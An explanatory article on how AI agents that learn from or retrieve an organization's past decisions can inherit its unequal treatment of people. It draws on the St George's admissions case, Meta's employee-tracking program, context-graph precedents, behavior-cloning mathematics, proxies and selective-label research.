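# How AI agents trained on an organization's past decisions inherit its unequal treatment of people

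## What does it mean for an agent to learn from past decisions?

Organizations keep decision logs, which are records of cases and what their staff decided, such as who got a loan or an interview, which customers got a refund, and how long each customer waited for a reply. An AI agent can learn from these logs. An agent is a system that takes actions or makes decisions on an organization's behalf, and today it usually runs on a language model. If the staff treated similar people differently, an agent that copies the staff can do the same.

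An agent copies past decisions when its label, the thing it learns to predict, is the decision a person made. A lender could instead use a different label, such as whether each borrower repaid. The agent would then have the faults of the repayment data, which may or may not resemble those of the loan officers. A language model also has biases from the text it was trained on before any company's records, so an agent can favor one group over another even where the staff never did.

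One of the earliest documented cases shows copying in nearly pure form, and it is decades older than language models.

### The admissions program at St George's

Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London and one of its admissions assessors, thought a computer could take over reading applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues sorted the forms and then wrote a program to do the same. Assessors rejected about three-quarters of some 2,500 yearly applicants on the written application alone, while about 70 percent of those who reached an interview got an offer. Franglen mainly wanted to save time, but he also hoped that applying identical rules to every form would make the decisions more consistent.

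In 1979 the program and the human assessors scored the same applicants. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reports that Franglen adjusted the program until its scores had a 90–95 percent correlation with the panel's gradings. (IEEE Spectrum gives the same figure as the share of cases in which the two agreed, a different statistic.) The school's administrators took the result as proof that the program could replace the panel, and by 1982 it did all the initial screening.

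The application form had no question about race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Those two entries were proxies, which are recorded features that partly reveal which group a person belongs to. An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three on average.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw the effect by chance in November 1986, when he walked past an office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) describes asking Evans to score one candidate twice, changing only the sex and ethnicity. The candidate scored 19 as a white man, which meant an interview, and 37 as a non-Caucasian woman, which meant a rejection because lower scores were better. The 18-point gap equals the sum of the two penalties that the official investigators found,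 which gives some support to Collier's recollection, published 34 years after the event. He had improvised a paired test, which compares the decisions on two cases that differ only in a signal of group membership.

Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced British law on race discrimination. In February 1988 the commission concluded that the school had directly discriminated on racial grounds. The school tried to trace people it might have wronged and offered places to three applicants it had turned down.

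The number of people who lost an interview is less certain than retellings suggest. Lowry and Macpherson put it at up to 60 a year among 2,000 applicants, counting those who lost out because of their sex or race. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) gives up to 60 non-Caucasian candidates in one year. The two accounts would be consistent if the commission calculated the number for a single year and others took that year as typical, but this is a guess. Neither account supports a total of 60 over the program's whole life, and nobody measured the total that comes from multiplying 60 by the four years Collier says the school used the program.

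Lowry and Macpherson are firm that the program added no new bias and only reflected what was already there. Their evidence is the 90–95 percent figure, which doesn't quite establish this. If the figure is a rate of agreement, the program and the panel differed on 100 to 200 of 2,000 applicants a year, more than the 60 whose interviews were at stake. If those disagreements fell mostly on one group, the program could have treated that group much more harshly or mildly than the panel did, with the same overall agreement. When Collier confronted Franglen, he replied, "It used to be worse", which could refer to an earlier version of the program or to the people it replaced.

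St George's looked good despite its program's bias, because it admitted more students from ethnic minorities than most other London medical schools. In its student body, 12 percent had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School. Younge explains that many minority applicants got in through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill the places still open once exam results are out. Of the non-Caucasian entrants, 37 percent came that way, compared with 11 percent of the Caucasian ones. They had the grades, so the school took them in the end, and the number of minority students barely reflected how the program had rated their forms. Nobody could compare the ethnic makeup of the students with that of the applicants, because the application form didn't record ethnicity.

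People inside the school had chances to notice the problem. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong, and that Evans raised the problem internally in 1984 but his manager told him to keep it confidential. Many of the staff did not know what the program contained. The commission had evidence because Franglen had written the penalties down, so investigators could read them. A panel of human assessors leaves no comparable record, and neither does a modern neural network.

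Franglen's program was barely machine learning by present standards, since he worked out the rules himself. But it had the same target as what researchers now call behavior cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to train a model to give the action that people took in the same situation. The program's design never depended on which applicants had gone on to become good doctors.

### How past decisions reach an agent today

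An organization now has several ways to hand its history to an agent, and they differ mostly in where the history ends up.

An agent can learn from past decisions through fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing language model further on new examples, changing its internal parameters. The examples might be transcripts of support calls, recordings of employees working through their screens, or rows of a decision log, with the case as the input and the staff's decision as the target. Because training adjusts the model to match what the staff did, it can absorb habits that nobody wrote down as policy. The agent no longer needs the records after training, so deleting a bad decision from the log does not change a model that has already learned from it.

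Meta made the most public attempt to gather such material. In April 2026 the company told its US staff that it was installing software on their work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with occasional snapshots of the screen. Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), which carries a Reuters story about the internal memos, says the program is called the Model Capability Initiative and is meant to build agents that can perform work tasks on their own. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, describes a narrower immediate aim. Meta's models were poor at basic computer use, such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and a spokesperson said they needed real examples of people doing these things. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees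 became training data* quotes a memo on the longer-term aim, in which Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, foresaw agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review.

At first employees could not opt out of the program, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against it, worried about passwords and immigration documents, among other things. In June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Then an engineer found that everyone at the company could access the collected data, including private conversations. Washenko (2026) reported the program's halt on June 22 in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), Meta calls the program suspended, not cancelled, and has not explained how it used the data or whether it trained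 any model on them.

The episode shows that Meta was willing to record its employees' ordinary work as training material and began to do so. It doesn't prove that any agent learned from the recordings, let alone that one learned to treat people unequally. Using menus and shortcuts is also very different from deciding who gets what. The worry is that one recording can capture both. When a recruiter opens an application, scrolls for a few seconds and clicks "reject", the recording contains the skill of using the software and the judgment about the applicant, and a model trained to reproduce the whole session would learn both. It is not public whether Meta captured anything like this.

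Other companies want similar material. Roytburg notes a January 2026 report that OpenAI was asking contractors, through the data firm Handshake AI, to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs with confidential parts removed. Those files are finished work, and they record decisions about people only indirectly. In November, *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (The Irish Times, 2026) described growing pressure on staff to communicate with one another in a form AI can harvest.

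A cheaper method leaves the model as it is. The developer puts some past cases and their outcomes in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. An insurer might show the model six old claims and the decision on each, then ask about a new one. The model tends to continue the pattern, so whoever picks the examples has a good deal of influence over the new decision. But that influence is easy to inspect, and it ends when someone changes the prompt.

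Picking past decisions by hand becomes impractical once there are thousands of cases, but software can search for the ones most like the new case. Each result is a decision trace, a stored account of one past decision, with its reasons and approvals, that an agent can look up as a precedent. A database that links these traces to the people, policies and earlier decisions involved is called a context graph. The term became popular in December 2025, when Jaya Gupta and Ashu Garg of the venture capital firm Foundation Capital published an essay that presented context graphs as AI's trillion-dollar opportunity. Neo4j, a company that sells graph databases, summarizes the argument as saying that business software has so far recorded what is true now, such as a customer's $50,000 credit limit, but not the reasons why, which experienced staff remember. If those reasons were recorded too, the argument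 goes, an agent could search for precedents that a long-serving employee would recall from memory.

In *What are decision traces in a context graph?*, Stegeman works through an example for Neo4j in which an AI support agent has approved a refund outside the standard time frame and a compliance officer wants to know why. The chat log records the conversation but not the agent's reasons. The decision trace records the policy the agent looked up, the order details it checked, each tool call and its result, and the final approval. When another request with the same parameters comes in, the agent retrieves the earlier trace as a precedent, "so the agent provides the same answer". In the sample code, the search returns up to three similar traces.

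Stegeman presents this as consistency, and for two customers with matching requests it is. But the precedents here are exceptions to the rule. If a company has mostly made exceptions for customers who write fluent, confident emails, a search for similar cases may find a generous precedent for the next fluent customer and a refusal for everybody else, each with a documented reason. Stegeman lets people weigh in on the precedents so that mistakes don't repeat. This should catch a bad trace, but it is less likely to catch a bad pattern across many traces, since each exception may look reasonable when a reviewer reads it alone.

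The refund example is limited evidence of inheritance because its traces record the agent's own earlier decisions. An agent that follows its own decisions can entrench an error, but it picks up the staff's habits only if someone loads the staff's decisions into the graph. Neo4j's financial services demonstration is closer to inheritance because its graph includes past decisions and the employees who made them. A user asks whether to raise a customer's credit limit by $25,000. The agent pulls up the customer's profile, finds three earlier rejections (one for suspected fraud, two from compliance reviews), searches for similar decisions and checks the relevant policies. It then recommends rejecting the request or escalating it to senior review. Its reasons include the earlier rejections and the country risk of the customer's employer, which is based in Yemen.

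That recommendation may well be sound. The fraud rejection followed 14 transactions in 29 minutes, which any bank would want to look at. But the recommendation uses a past refusal as grounds for a new one, so an unfair refusal would count against the same person again. An employer's country can also be a proxy for national origin.

All of this is a vendor's illustration. It shows that software for retrieving precedents exists and runs, but not how many companies let it influence real refunds or credit limits. Dharmesh Shah, chief technology officer of the software company HubSpot, liked the idea when he wrote about it in January 2026, but thought most companies were nowhere near ready and still struggled to bring their basic data together. Sellers have moved faster. Forrester's *We’ve Been Building The Foundation For 40 Years* describes several firms scrambling for position after the Foundation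 Capital essay, and the workplace-software company ServiceNow announcing a product named Context Engine. The analyst complains that little of this is new, because many disciplines have been building pieces of such graphs for years.

### Which differences are unfair?

A single word like "bias" is not enough to describe both disparities and unequal treatment, because either can occur without the other. A disparity is a difference between groups in how often they get a favorable decision, whatever its cause. Unequal treatment means making different decisions about people who are alike in everything that ought to matter. At St George's, for example, the headcount looked fine even though the screening was discriminatory.

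Suppose a phone company sells a service tier with faster support, and 90 percent of customers on the paid tier get a reply within an hour, compared with 30 percent on the standard tier. If 60 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B pay for the tier, then 66 percent of group A and 42 percent of group B get a fast reply. The disparity is 24 points, even though customers on the same tier had the same chance of a fast reply, whichever group they belonged to. An agent that learned from the company's log to answer paying customers first, as the company intended, would reproduce that disparity.

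Suppose an airline has the same two tiers, group B is the one that mostly pays, and staff are slower with customers whose names suggest they belong to group B. The figures for both companies are invented.

| Company | Group | Share on paid tier | Fast replies, paid tier | Fast replies, standard tier | Fast replies overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone company | A | 60% | 90% | 30% | 66% |
| Phone company | B | 20% | 90% | 30% | 42% |
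| Airline | A | 20% | 90% | 30% | 42% |
| Airline | B | 60% | 60% | 15% | 42% |

The airline shows no disparity in the last column, but a customer from group B who pays the same price for the same promise gets a fast reply 60 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a customer from group A, and nothing about their requests explains the difference. An auditor who looked only at that column would flag the phone company and pass the airline. Clearing had a similar effect at St George's.

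Nobody can tell from a log of past decisions which factors ought to matter. Lowry and Macpherson grant that a medical school can legitimately care about applicants' English, since doctors need it. But they argue that a foreign name is a poor way to judge it, and that everyone who applied on the form in question would have had a good command of English anyway. The concern was legitimate, but it did not apply to the people it counted against. Any company will face similar arguments when it has to decide whether a customer's years of loyalty, or the tone of an email, should affect a refund.

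Institutional bias is unequal treatment that recurs across an organization's decisions, whether or not anyone intends it. One assessor's grudge would not qualify. At St George's, the pattern in the panel's gradings was regular enough for Franglen to turn it into a numerical rule. That regularity also makes institutional bias easier to copy than one person's whims, which may differ from the next person's.

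Under the legal doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral-looking rule can be unlawful because it burdens a protected group without adequate justification. A protected group is one whose members share a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. British law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination. The phone company's paid tier looks neutral, but if group B is protected, the company might have to defend it. Charging more for a service that costs more to provide is a fairly good defense. A company that always answered phone calls before emails would burden deaf customers, and habit alone would not justify the practice. The attorney general of Massachusetts has applied disparate impact to automated lending at Earnest, a student-loan company.

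The commission needed no argument of that kind against St George's, because the program sorted applicants by race and then penalized one of the groups. A language model fine-tuned on the same panel's gradings would have no such identifiable step. It would use surname and place of birth as inputs and tend to grade that group lower, and lawyers could argue at length about which kind of discrimination that was.

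## How does copying decisions carry unequal treatment into an agent?

Behavior cloning gives a model credit for predicting what staff did, and an unfair decision earns as much credit as a fair one.

### The cloning objective and its solution

Let $s$ stand for a situation, meaning everything the log records about a case before the decision, and $a$ for the action that staff took. A model $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each possible action. Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, state the standard objective, which is to find the model that maximizes the average log-probability of the recorded actions:

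$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Take 100 identical claims, of which staff approved 70. A model that approves such claims with probability $p$ scores $70\log p + 30\log(1-p)$. The slope of that expression, $70/p - 30/(1-p)$, is zero at $p = 0.7$, and every other value of $p$ scores lower. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, give the general solution for a log with a finite list of situations:

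$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{\text{number of records of action } a \text{ in situation } s}{\text{number of records of situation } s}$$

The best possible clone takes each action as often as staff took it in the same situation. If a situation never appears in the log, the training objective doesn't determine what the clone does. Xu and colleagues assign equal probability to every action in that case, while a neural network generalizes from cases that look similar.

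Fine-tuning a language model usually has the same objective. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) treat it as imitation learning and note that maximizing likelihood works by cloning the demonstrator's whole distribution of answers, without working out which answers are correct.

In a made-up example, a retailer's staff approved 70 percent of refund claims from group A and 45 percent from group B. The groups are the same size, and their claims did not differ in any way that should affect approval. An agent trained on these decisions, with the customer's group as an input, will learn approval probabilities of 0.70 for A and 0.45 for B. If it samples its decisions from those probabilities instead of always taking the more likely action, it reproduces the 25-point gap.

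A fairer agent would score worse at copying the past decisions. The table gives the average loss per record, which is the objective above with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

| Agent | Approves A | Approves B | Average loss per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies staff | 70% | 45% | 0.650 |
| Gives everyone the overall rate | 57.5% | 57.5% | 0.682 |
| Gives everyone group A's rate | 70% | 70% | 0.717 |

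Collecting more records from the same staff does not correct the unequal treatment. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster et al., 2024) proves that a clone converges on its demonstrator, even an inconsistent one, as long as the demonstrator's behavior is among the candidates that training can choose from. The bound on the distance between clone and demonstrator shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of records, so doubling the log halves the bound. The clone therefore reproduces the 45 percent along with the rest of the staff's behavior.

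Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, ask what happens when the demonstrator is flawed and the learner ought to do better. They write the flawed policy as a mixture:

$$\pi_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^{\star} + \eta\,\nu$$

Here $\pi^{\star}$ is the policy worth copying, $\nu$ is a source of bad decisions, and $\eta$ is the share of decisions that come from it. The paper's examples are typos and slips in reasoning, but the refund staff fit the formula too. Their numbers look as if they refused about 36 percent of group B's claims out of hand and treated the rest like group A's. Ordinary cloning is guaranteed to approach the mixture, not $\pi^{\star}$. If each case is a single decision, a retailer that knew the 36 percent figure could correct for it by division. Over a chain of decisions, such as a long support conversation, the number of records the retailer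 would need can grow exponentially with the length of the chain, even if it knew $\eta$ and $\nu$ exactly, and few retailers will know either.

### Taking the group out of the records

Suppose the retailer tries to remove the unequal treatment by deleting each customer's group from the log, but keeps the postcode. There are two postcodes, one with mostly group A residents and the other with mostly group B, and 90 percent of customers live in the postcode where their own group is the majority.

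In group A's postcode, $0.9 \times 70 + 0.1 \times 45 = 67.5$ percent of the claims in the log were approved. In group B's, the rate was $0.1 \times 70 + 0.9 \times 45 = 47.5$ percent. The agent learns these two rates and applies them to new customers. Since 90 percent of group A lives in the first postcode and 10 percent in the second, the agent approves $0.9 \times 67.5 + 0.1 \times 47.5 = 65.5$ percent of group A's claims. The same calculation gives 49.5 percent for group B. The gap between the groups is therefore 16 points, compared with 25 in the original decisions, although the agent has no record of anyone's group.

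If the proxy matches the group for a share $q$ of customers, the remaining gap is $(2q-1)^2$ times the original. The factor is squared because the mismatch shrinks the gap twice, once when the agent learns a rate for each postcode and again when it applies that rate to the people who live there.

| Postcode matches group | Gap that survives |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 point |
| 70% | 4 points |
| 80% | 9 points |
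| 90% | 16 points |
| 99% | 24 points |

So the stronger the proxy, the more of the bias it carries, from little to nearly all of it. Multiple proxies can carry more together than one does alone. If the log held a second clue, as reliable as the postcode and independent of it within each group, the surviving gap would rise from 16 points to 19.5.

Deleting the group from the data also disadvantages some people whom the staff had not. The staff never penalized anyone for their address, so a customer from group A who lives in group B's postcode had a 70 percent chance with them. The same customer has a 47.5 percent chance with the agent.

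### Clues in names, dialect and free text

A conventional credit model can use a proxy only if its data includes a column for it, whereas a language model reads the whole email. The language model has also learned from its training text which names, neighborhoods, schools and phrases tend to go together, so it starts with many of the associations that a smaller model would have to find in the log of past decisions. For example, "I've already sent it back" and "I done sent it back" make the same claim, but the second uses a construction common in African American English and Southern American English. If staff were slower to refund people who write that way, the phrasing would help predict their decisions, and a model trained on those decisions would learn to use it.

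Some of this information survives even when researchers remove the obvious markers. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that job applications still predicted race and gender quite accurately after names, pronouns, titles and colleges were removed. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that open-weight language models identified the target group in de-identified résumés at an overall rate of 0.757. Every model succeeded every time with the most prominent cues, but the rate for the faintest cues ranged from 0.086 to 0.690 depending on the model, so an audit of one model is a poor guide to other models.

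Other results are weaker. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026), models guessed the gender of medical residency applicants from their recommendation letters with only 63 percent accuracy after names and pronouns had been neutralized. Masking the most telling words lowered this only to 60 percent. If the refund agent could guess a customer's group with 63 percent accuracy, between 1.7 and 6.5 of the 25 points would remain. The low figure applies if every message gives the same faint hint, and the high one if about a quarter of the messages reveal the group and the others reveal nothing. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined anonymized German résumés written by language models and found gender strongly recoverable and ethnicity hardly at all. The words that revealed gender included *Sport* and *ergebnisorientiert* ("goal-oriented"),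 which few people would think to redact.

A model may be able to infer a person's group without using it in decisions. Cloning trains the model to use it if staff treated the groups differently, because any clue to the group then lowers the training loss. *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and Cato, 2022) comes closest to showing the whole sequence. Models could identify patients' race from clinical notes that didn't explicitly mention it, while human experts could not do so accurately from the same notes. In a simulation, models trained on those notes could still perpetuate existing bias in treatment decisions. The simulation doesn't establish how often this happens in hospitals, but the results suggest that a manager who finds nothing about race in a redacted log still knows very little about what a model will find in it.

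### What the log leaves out

In practice, the claims are identical only in what the log records, though the example has so far treated them as identical in every way. Staff usually know more than the log records. A clerk may have held the broken kettle or heard the customer's voice, for example. Sriraman and colleagues mention the equivalent problem in robotics, where a human demonstrator has more sensory input than the robot learning from the demonstration.

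Suppose the refund clerks paid everyone with a receipt and nobody else. Of the claimants, 70 percent of group A and 45 percent of group B had receipts, but the software had no field for recording them. The log would look exactly as it did before, so no amount of training on it could distinguish these fair clerks from the biased ones. Here the unequal treatment begins with the agent, which approves 70 percent of group A and 45 percent of group B whether or not they have receipts. A group B customer with a receipt, whom the clerks would always have paid, is now refused 55 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a group A customer with a receipt.

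Leaving information out of the log can also weaken a bias. If clerks on the phone were reacting to accents, but the log contains no recordings or anything else that correlates with accent, an agent trained on it can't learn that reaction. It would give everyone the average rate.

Logs often contain reasons as well as decisions, but the recorded reason may not be the real one. A clerk who refuses a claim on a hunch still has to fill in the box marked "reason", and is likely to choose something respectable, such as "insufficient evidence". An agent trained on such entries learns to produce the refusal and the respectable reason together. The decision traces described earlier have the same weakness if people fill them in after deciding. Language models already do something similar without any company's records. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025)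 warns that in résumé screening, where a plausible justification is easy to produce, a model's written reasoning may leave out what drove the decision.

Free-text notes can hold opinions about customers too. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, tested how biased remarks affect an agent that stores its conversations and consults them later. Simulated users asked ordinary questions over 100 turns, and some included a story with the question, such as one that blamed a setback at work on a particular group. As the stories accumulated, the agents' judgments on unrelated matters such as salaries and credit became more biased, and the bias spread to groups and topics that the stories had not covered. A clerk's note that "these people always try it on" would enter an agent's memory in much the same way, but the experiment used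 user stories generated by the researchers and did not include staff notes.

### Causal confusion

Even when the real reason for a decision is in the log, a clone may learn to rely on something that merely accompanies the decision. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two models that learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. One model sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the road with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well. On the road, the first model drives badly because it brakes only when the light is on, and the light comes on only when someone brakes. The second model, which has less information, brakes for pedestrians.

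They then produced the effect in video games by printing the player's previous action in a corner of the screen. In Pong, a model shown this number predicted held-out recordings better than a model without it, but played worse. They also cite another team's earlier driving experiments, in which a model with access to the car's recent path predicted the human driver better than a model without it, but covered about half the distance and had nearly twice the collisions.

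A refund log can easily record a sign of a coming refusal that an agent mistakes for a reason to refuse. Suppose clerks who intend to refuse a claim tend to ask for extra photographs first, and the log records the request. An agent trained to copy their decisions may learn that requests for photographs lead to refusals. Once running, it makes those requests itself, and may then refuse people because it asked them for photographs. If clerks asked group B for photographs more often, this apparently neutral field carries the difference into the agent's decisions.

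The confusion can hurt a group even if the staff were fair. Suppose the clerks refused claims that arrived after 30 days, and customers in group B's postcode were late more often because they had no shop nearby. A model may rely on the postcode because it has its own column, while the arrival date is somewhere in the correspondence. The model would then predict most of the clerks' decisions correctly but also refuse people in that postcode who claimed on time. A retailer that tests the agent on held-out records may not notice, because postcode and lateness are correlated there too. The error would show if a shop opened nearby and customers stopped being late, but the agent kept refusing their claims.

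It is uncertain how far the driving results apply to refunds. De Haan and colleagues studied tasks in which each action changes what the model observes next. That is true of a support agent that asks questions, waits and replies again, but not of a single decision on a finished application. The support agent would be particularly prone to one form of the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes clones that mostly repeat their previous action, because in the recordings one action usually resembles the one before. Human support staff seldom reverse a refusal within a conversation, so a clone could learn to repeat its first answer whatever the customer sends next. Researchers were still trying to reduce causal confusion in 2025, when *GABRIL* used recordings of where human demonstrators were looking.

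De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to intervene by switching the brake light on or off, keeping everything else the same, and watching what the expert does. The expert's braking won't change, which rules out the light as a cause. For refunds, this means giving clerks the same claim twice with only the postcode changed. Collier improvised the same paired test at St George's, but used it on the program instead of the staff.

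### Examples and precedents in the prompt

The frequency formula describes training, so it does not apply to an agent that takes its precedents from the prompt. It takes experiments to find out whether such an agent still picks up a bias from them.

In *DemoShapley*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2024) showed ChatGPT-3.5 16 solved examples, then asked it to predict from census records whether people had high incomes. They varied how unequal the sexes were in the examples and kept them equal in the test cases. With balanced examples, the share of people whom the model labeled high earners differed between the sexes by 2.9 percentage points. The gap was 11.2 points at half the maximum imbalance and 14.6 at the maximum, where every example from one sex was a high earner and none from the other was. A model that copied those frequencies would have shown a gap of 100 points, so ChatGPT reproduced only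 a fraction of the inequality. The result also depends on how the researchers chose the examples. With a different selection method, the gap was 13.6 points for balanced examples and rose only to 15.6.

Later studies also find that examples matter, but they don't settle how much. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026), small models given no examples did no better than chance on the same kind of census task and showed almost no racial gap. Adding examples made them more accurate and introduced racial bias in every model. Some of this change is unavoidable, since a model that is guessing can't treat groups differently. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, found that language models look considerably fairer on artificially balanced test cases than on realistic ones, which is a reason not to read Xie and colleagues' percentages as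 forecasts. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, had models invent new records instead of judging people, and skews in the examples carried over into those records too.

None of these experiments used an organization's decisions, but *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer. The researchers gave a model a written refund or claims policy, a new request and three past cases, and changed only the decisions attached to the past cases. The requests were close calls, which the main model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, approved on some tries and denied on others. The past cases were copies of the new request with a few details changed. In one request, a customer wanted a refund for a game after an update removed its online mode. DeepSeek approved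 it once in six tries when it saw no past cases. It never approved the request when the three past cases were marked as denied, and approved it all six times when the same cases were marked as approved.

Changing the decisions in the precedents from denial to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by an average of 41.7 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 32.7, across 65 requests under nine paraphrased public policies. Stronger facts in the past cases lowered approval rates, possibly because a request looks weaker beside three strong ones. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the new request. Without precedents, it approved 55.1 percent of requests.

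| Decision shown with the past cases | Facts of the past cases support approval | Facts of the past cases support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

The approval rate was lowest, at 5.6 percent, when the past claims deserved approval but were denied, which is the kind of record unequal treatment produces. When the past denials were justified, the rate was 28.7 percent. So on close calls like these, an unfair denial in the database hurts the next customer's chances more than a fair one does.

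Yao and colleagues never varied the customers' group, so the size of any resulting gap can only be estimated from assumptions. A search might return near-copies only from the customer's own group if it matched on postcode or writing style. At the refund staff's rates, an average of 2.1 of the three precedents would then be approvals for a customer from group A, and 1.35 for one from group B. If the effect grows in proportion to the number of approvals, the agent would favor group A by about 10 points on close calls. Looser matches would produce a smaller gap. When the precedents were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, switching their decisions moved DeepSeek's approval rate by only 9 points, which would make the gap about 2 points.

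## When does training on biased records weaken or reverse the bias?

An organization can also train a model to predict the outcomes of its decisions, such as whether borrowers repaid or recruits did well. Such a model can favor the group that the staff disfavored, even though biased decisions determined whose outcomes were in the training data.

The outcomes exist only for people the staff selected. A lender, for example, doesn't know whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove that under certain conditions training on selective labels weakens the bias, even though the disfavored group gets fewer chances to prove itself.

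### Three labels from the same records

Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In each group, 50 applicants are strong and have an 80 percent chance of succeeding in the job, and 50 are weak and have a 40 percent chance. The manager can tell them apart at interview, but the records don't show who is strong. The manager hires everyone from group A and only the strong applicants from group B. This is unequal treatment because weak applicants are hired only if they belong to group A.

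Of the 100 people hired from A, 60 succeed. Of the 50 hired from B, 40 succeed. An engineer could build three different models from these records.

| Label | Whose records | Group A | Group B | Model favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the job | People hired | 60% | 80% | B |
| Hired or not | All applicants | 100% | 50% | A |
| Success, counting everyone not hired as a failure | All applicants | 60% | 40% | A |

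Only the first model reverses the bias. The second copies the manager's decisions. The third counts everyone the manager turned down as a failure, even though it seems to measure performance. An engineer could easily build the third model by accident, by filling the blanks in a "successful employee" column with zeros. Rambachan and Roth note that this practice is common in some medical applications, where a model might, for example, treat an untested patient as free of the disease.

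None of the three models rates the groups accurately. If the manager had hired everyone, 60 percent of each group would have succeeded, so the first model overrates group B by 20 points. An employer that used it to fill 100 places from a similar pool would reverse the bias, hiring all of group B and none of group A, and rejecting strong applicants from A in favor of weak ones from B.

The refund clerks in the earlier examples could leave similar records. If they approved group B's claims only when the evidence was overwhelming, few of those approved claims would turn out to be fraudulent. A model trained to predict fraud among approved claims would then rate group B as a lower risk than group A, while a model trained to copy the clerks' decisions would still refuse group B's claims unless the evidence was overwhelming.

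### Why a more biased manager can produce a more favorable model

Rambachan and Roth set out their model for police searches and then extend it to hiring, lending and college admissions. In the hiring version, let $Y$ be 1 if an applicant would succeed and 0 otherwise. $X$ is what the records show about the applicant, $U$ is what only the manager sees, and $R$ is 1 for members of the disfavored group and 0 for everyone else. The manager hires an applicant if

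$$E[Y \mid X, U, R]\ \geq\ c + \tau R$$

The left side is the applicant's chance of success given everything the manager knows, and $c$ is the ordinary threshold for getting the job. Economists call the extra amount $\tau$ a taste for discrimination. The manager assesses the disfavored group accurately but requires a higher chance of success to hire its members. An engineer then trains a model on the people hired, using $X$ and $R$ to predict $Y$.

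The theorem is that as $\tau$ rises, the model's prediction for the disfavored group rises or stays the same, and its prediction for the other group doesn't change.

1. Take applicants from one group whose records look the same. Each one's chance of success is the average for all of them, $\mu$, plus an amount $U^*$ that reflects what only the manager can see.
2. The manager hires those for whom $U^*$ is at least $c + \tau R - \mu$. The success rate among the people hired is therefore $\mu$ plus the average of $U^*$ above that cutoff.
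3. A larger $\tau$ raises the cutoff for the disfavored group. When a cutoff rises, the average of the values above it can't fall. For the other group $R$ is 0, so $\tau$ drops out and nothing changes.

With either of the other two labels, the effect is the opposite. A manager who sets a higher bar for the disfavored group hires fewer people from it, and fewer people from it are both hired and successful. Rambachan and Roth attribute the difference to where the bias enters. It affects only who is in the data if the label is success among people hired, but it affects the label itself if the label is the hiring decision, or success with refusals counted as failures.

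The theorem compares a more biased manager with a less biased one, and doesn't guarantee that the model will favor the disfavored group overall. Suppose strong applicants from B succeeded only 55 percent of the time and weak ones 45 percent, perhaps because colleagues gave them less help. The records would show a 50 percent success rate for B if a manager hired them all, and 55 percent if the manager hired only the strong ones. The bias raises B's score, but the model still gives A a higher score, 60 percent.

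The result also depends on the manager knowing something relevant that the records lack. If the manager had picked 50 people from B at random, 60 percent of them would have succeeded, the same as in A, and the first model would favor neither group. If the records had shown which applicants were strong, the model would have compared strong applicants across the two groups, and their success rate was 80 percent in both. The theorem still holds if the manager's assessments contain some random error, as long as the errors are unrelated to the applicants' quality and follow a fairly ordinary distribution. But Rambachan and Roth caution that a manager who believes a false stereotype, or who finds one group harder to assess, could produce a different pattern.

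If the engineer deletes the group from the records, proxies can preserve the reversal just as they can preserve an inherited bias. With the two postcodes from the earlier refund example, where 90 percent of people live in their own group's postcode, the first model would favor B by about 12 points instead of 20. The reversal isn't guaranteed here either. Suppose a stricter manager turns away only members of B who live in A's postcode. The remaining recruits from that postcode are stronger on average, so the model raises its score for the postcode, and most of the people who benefit belong to A.

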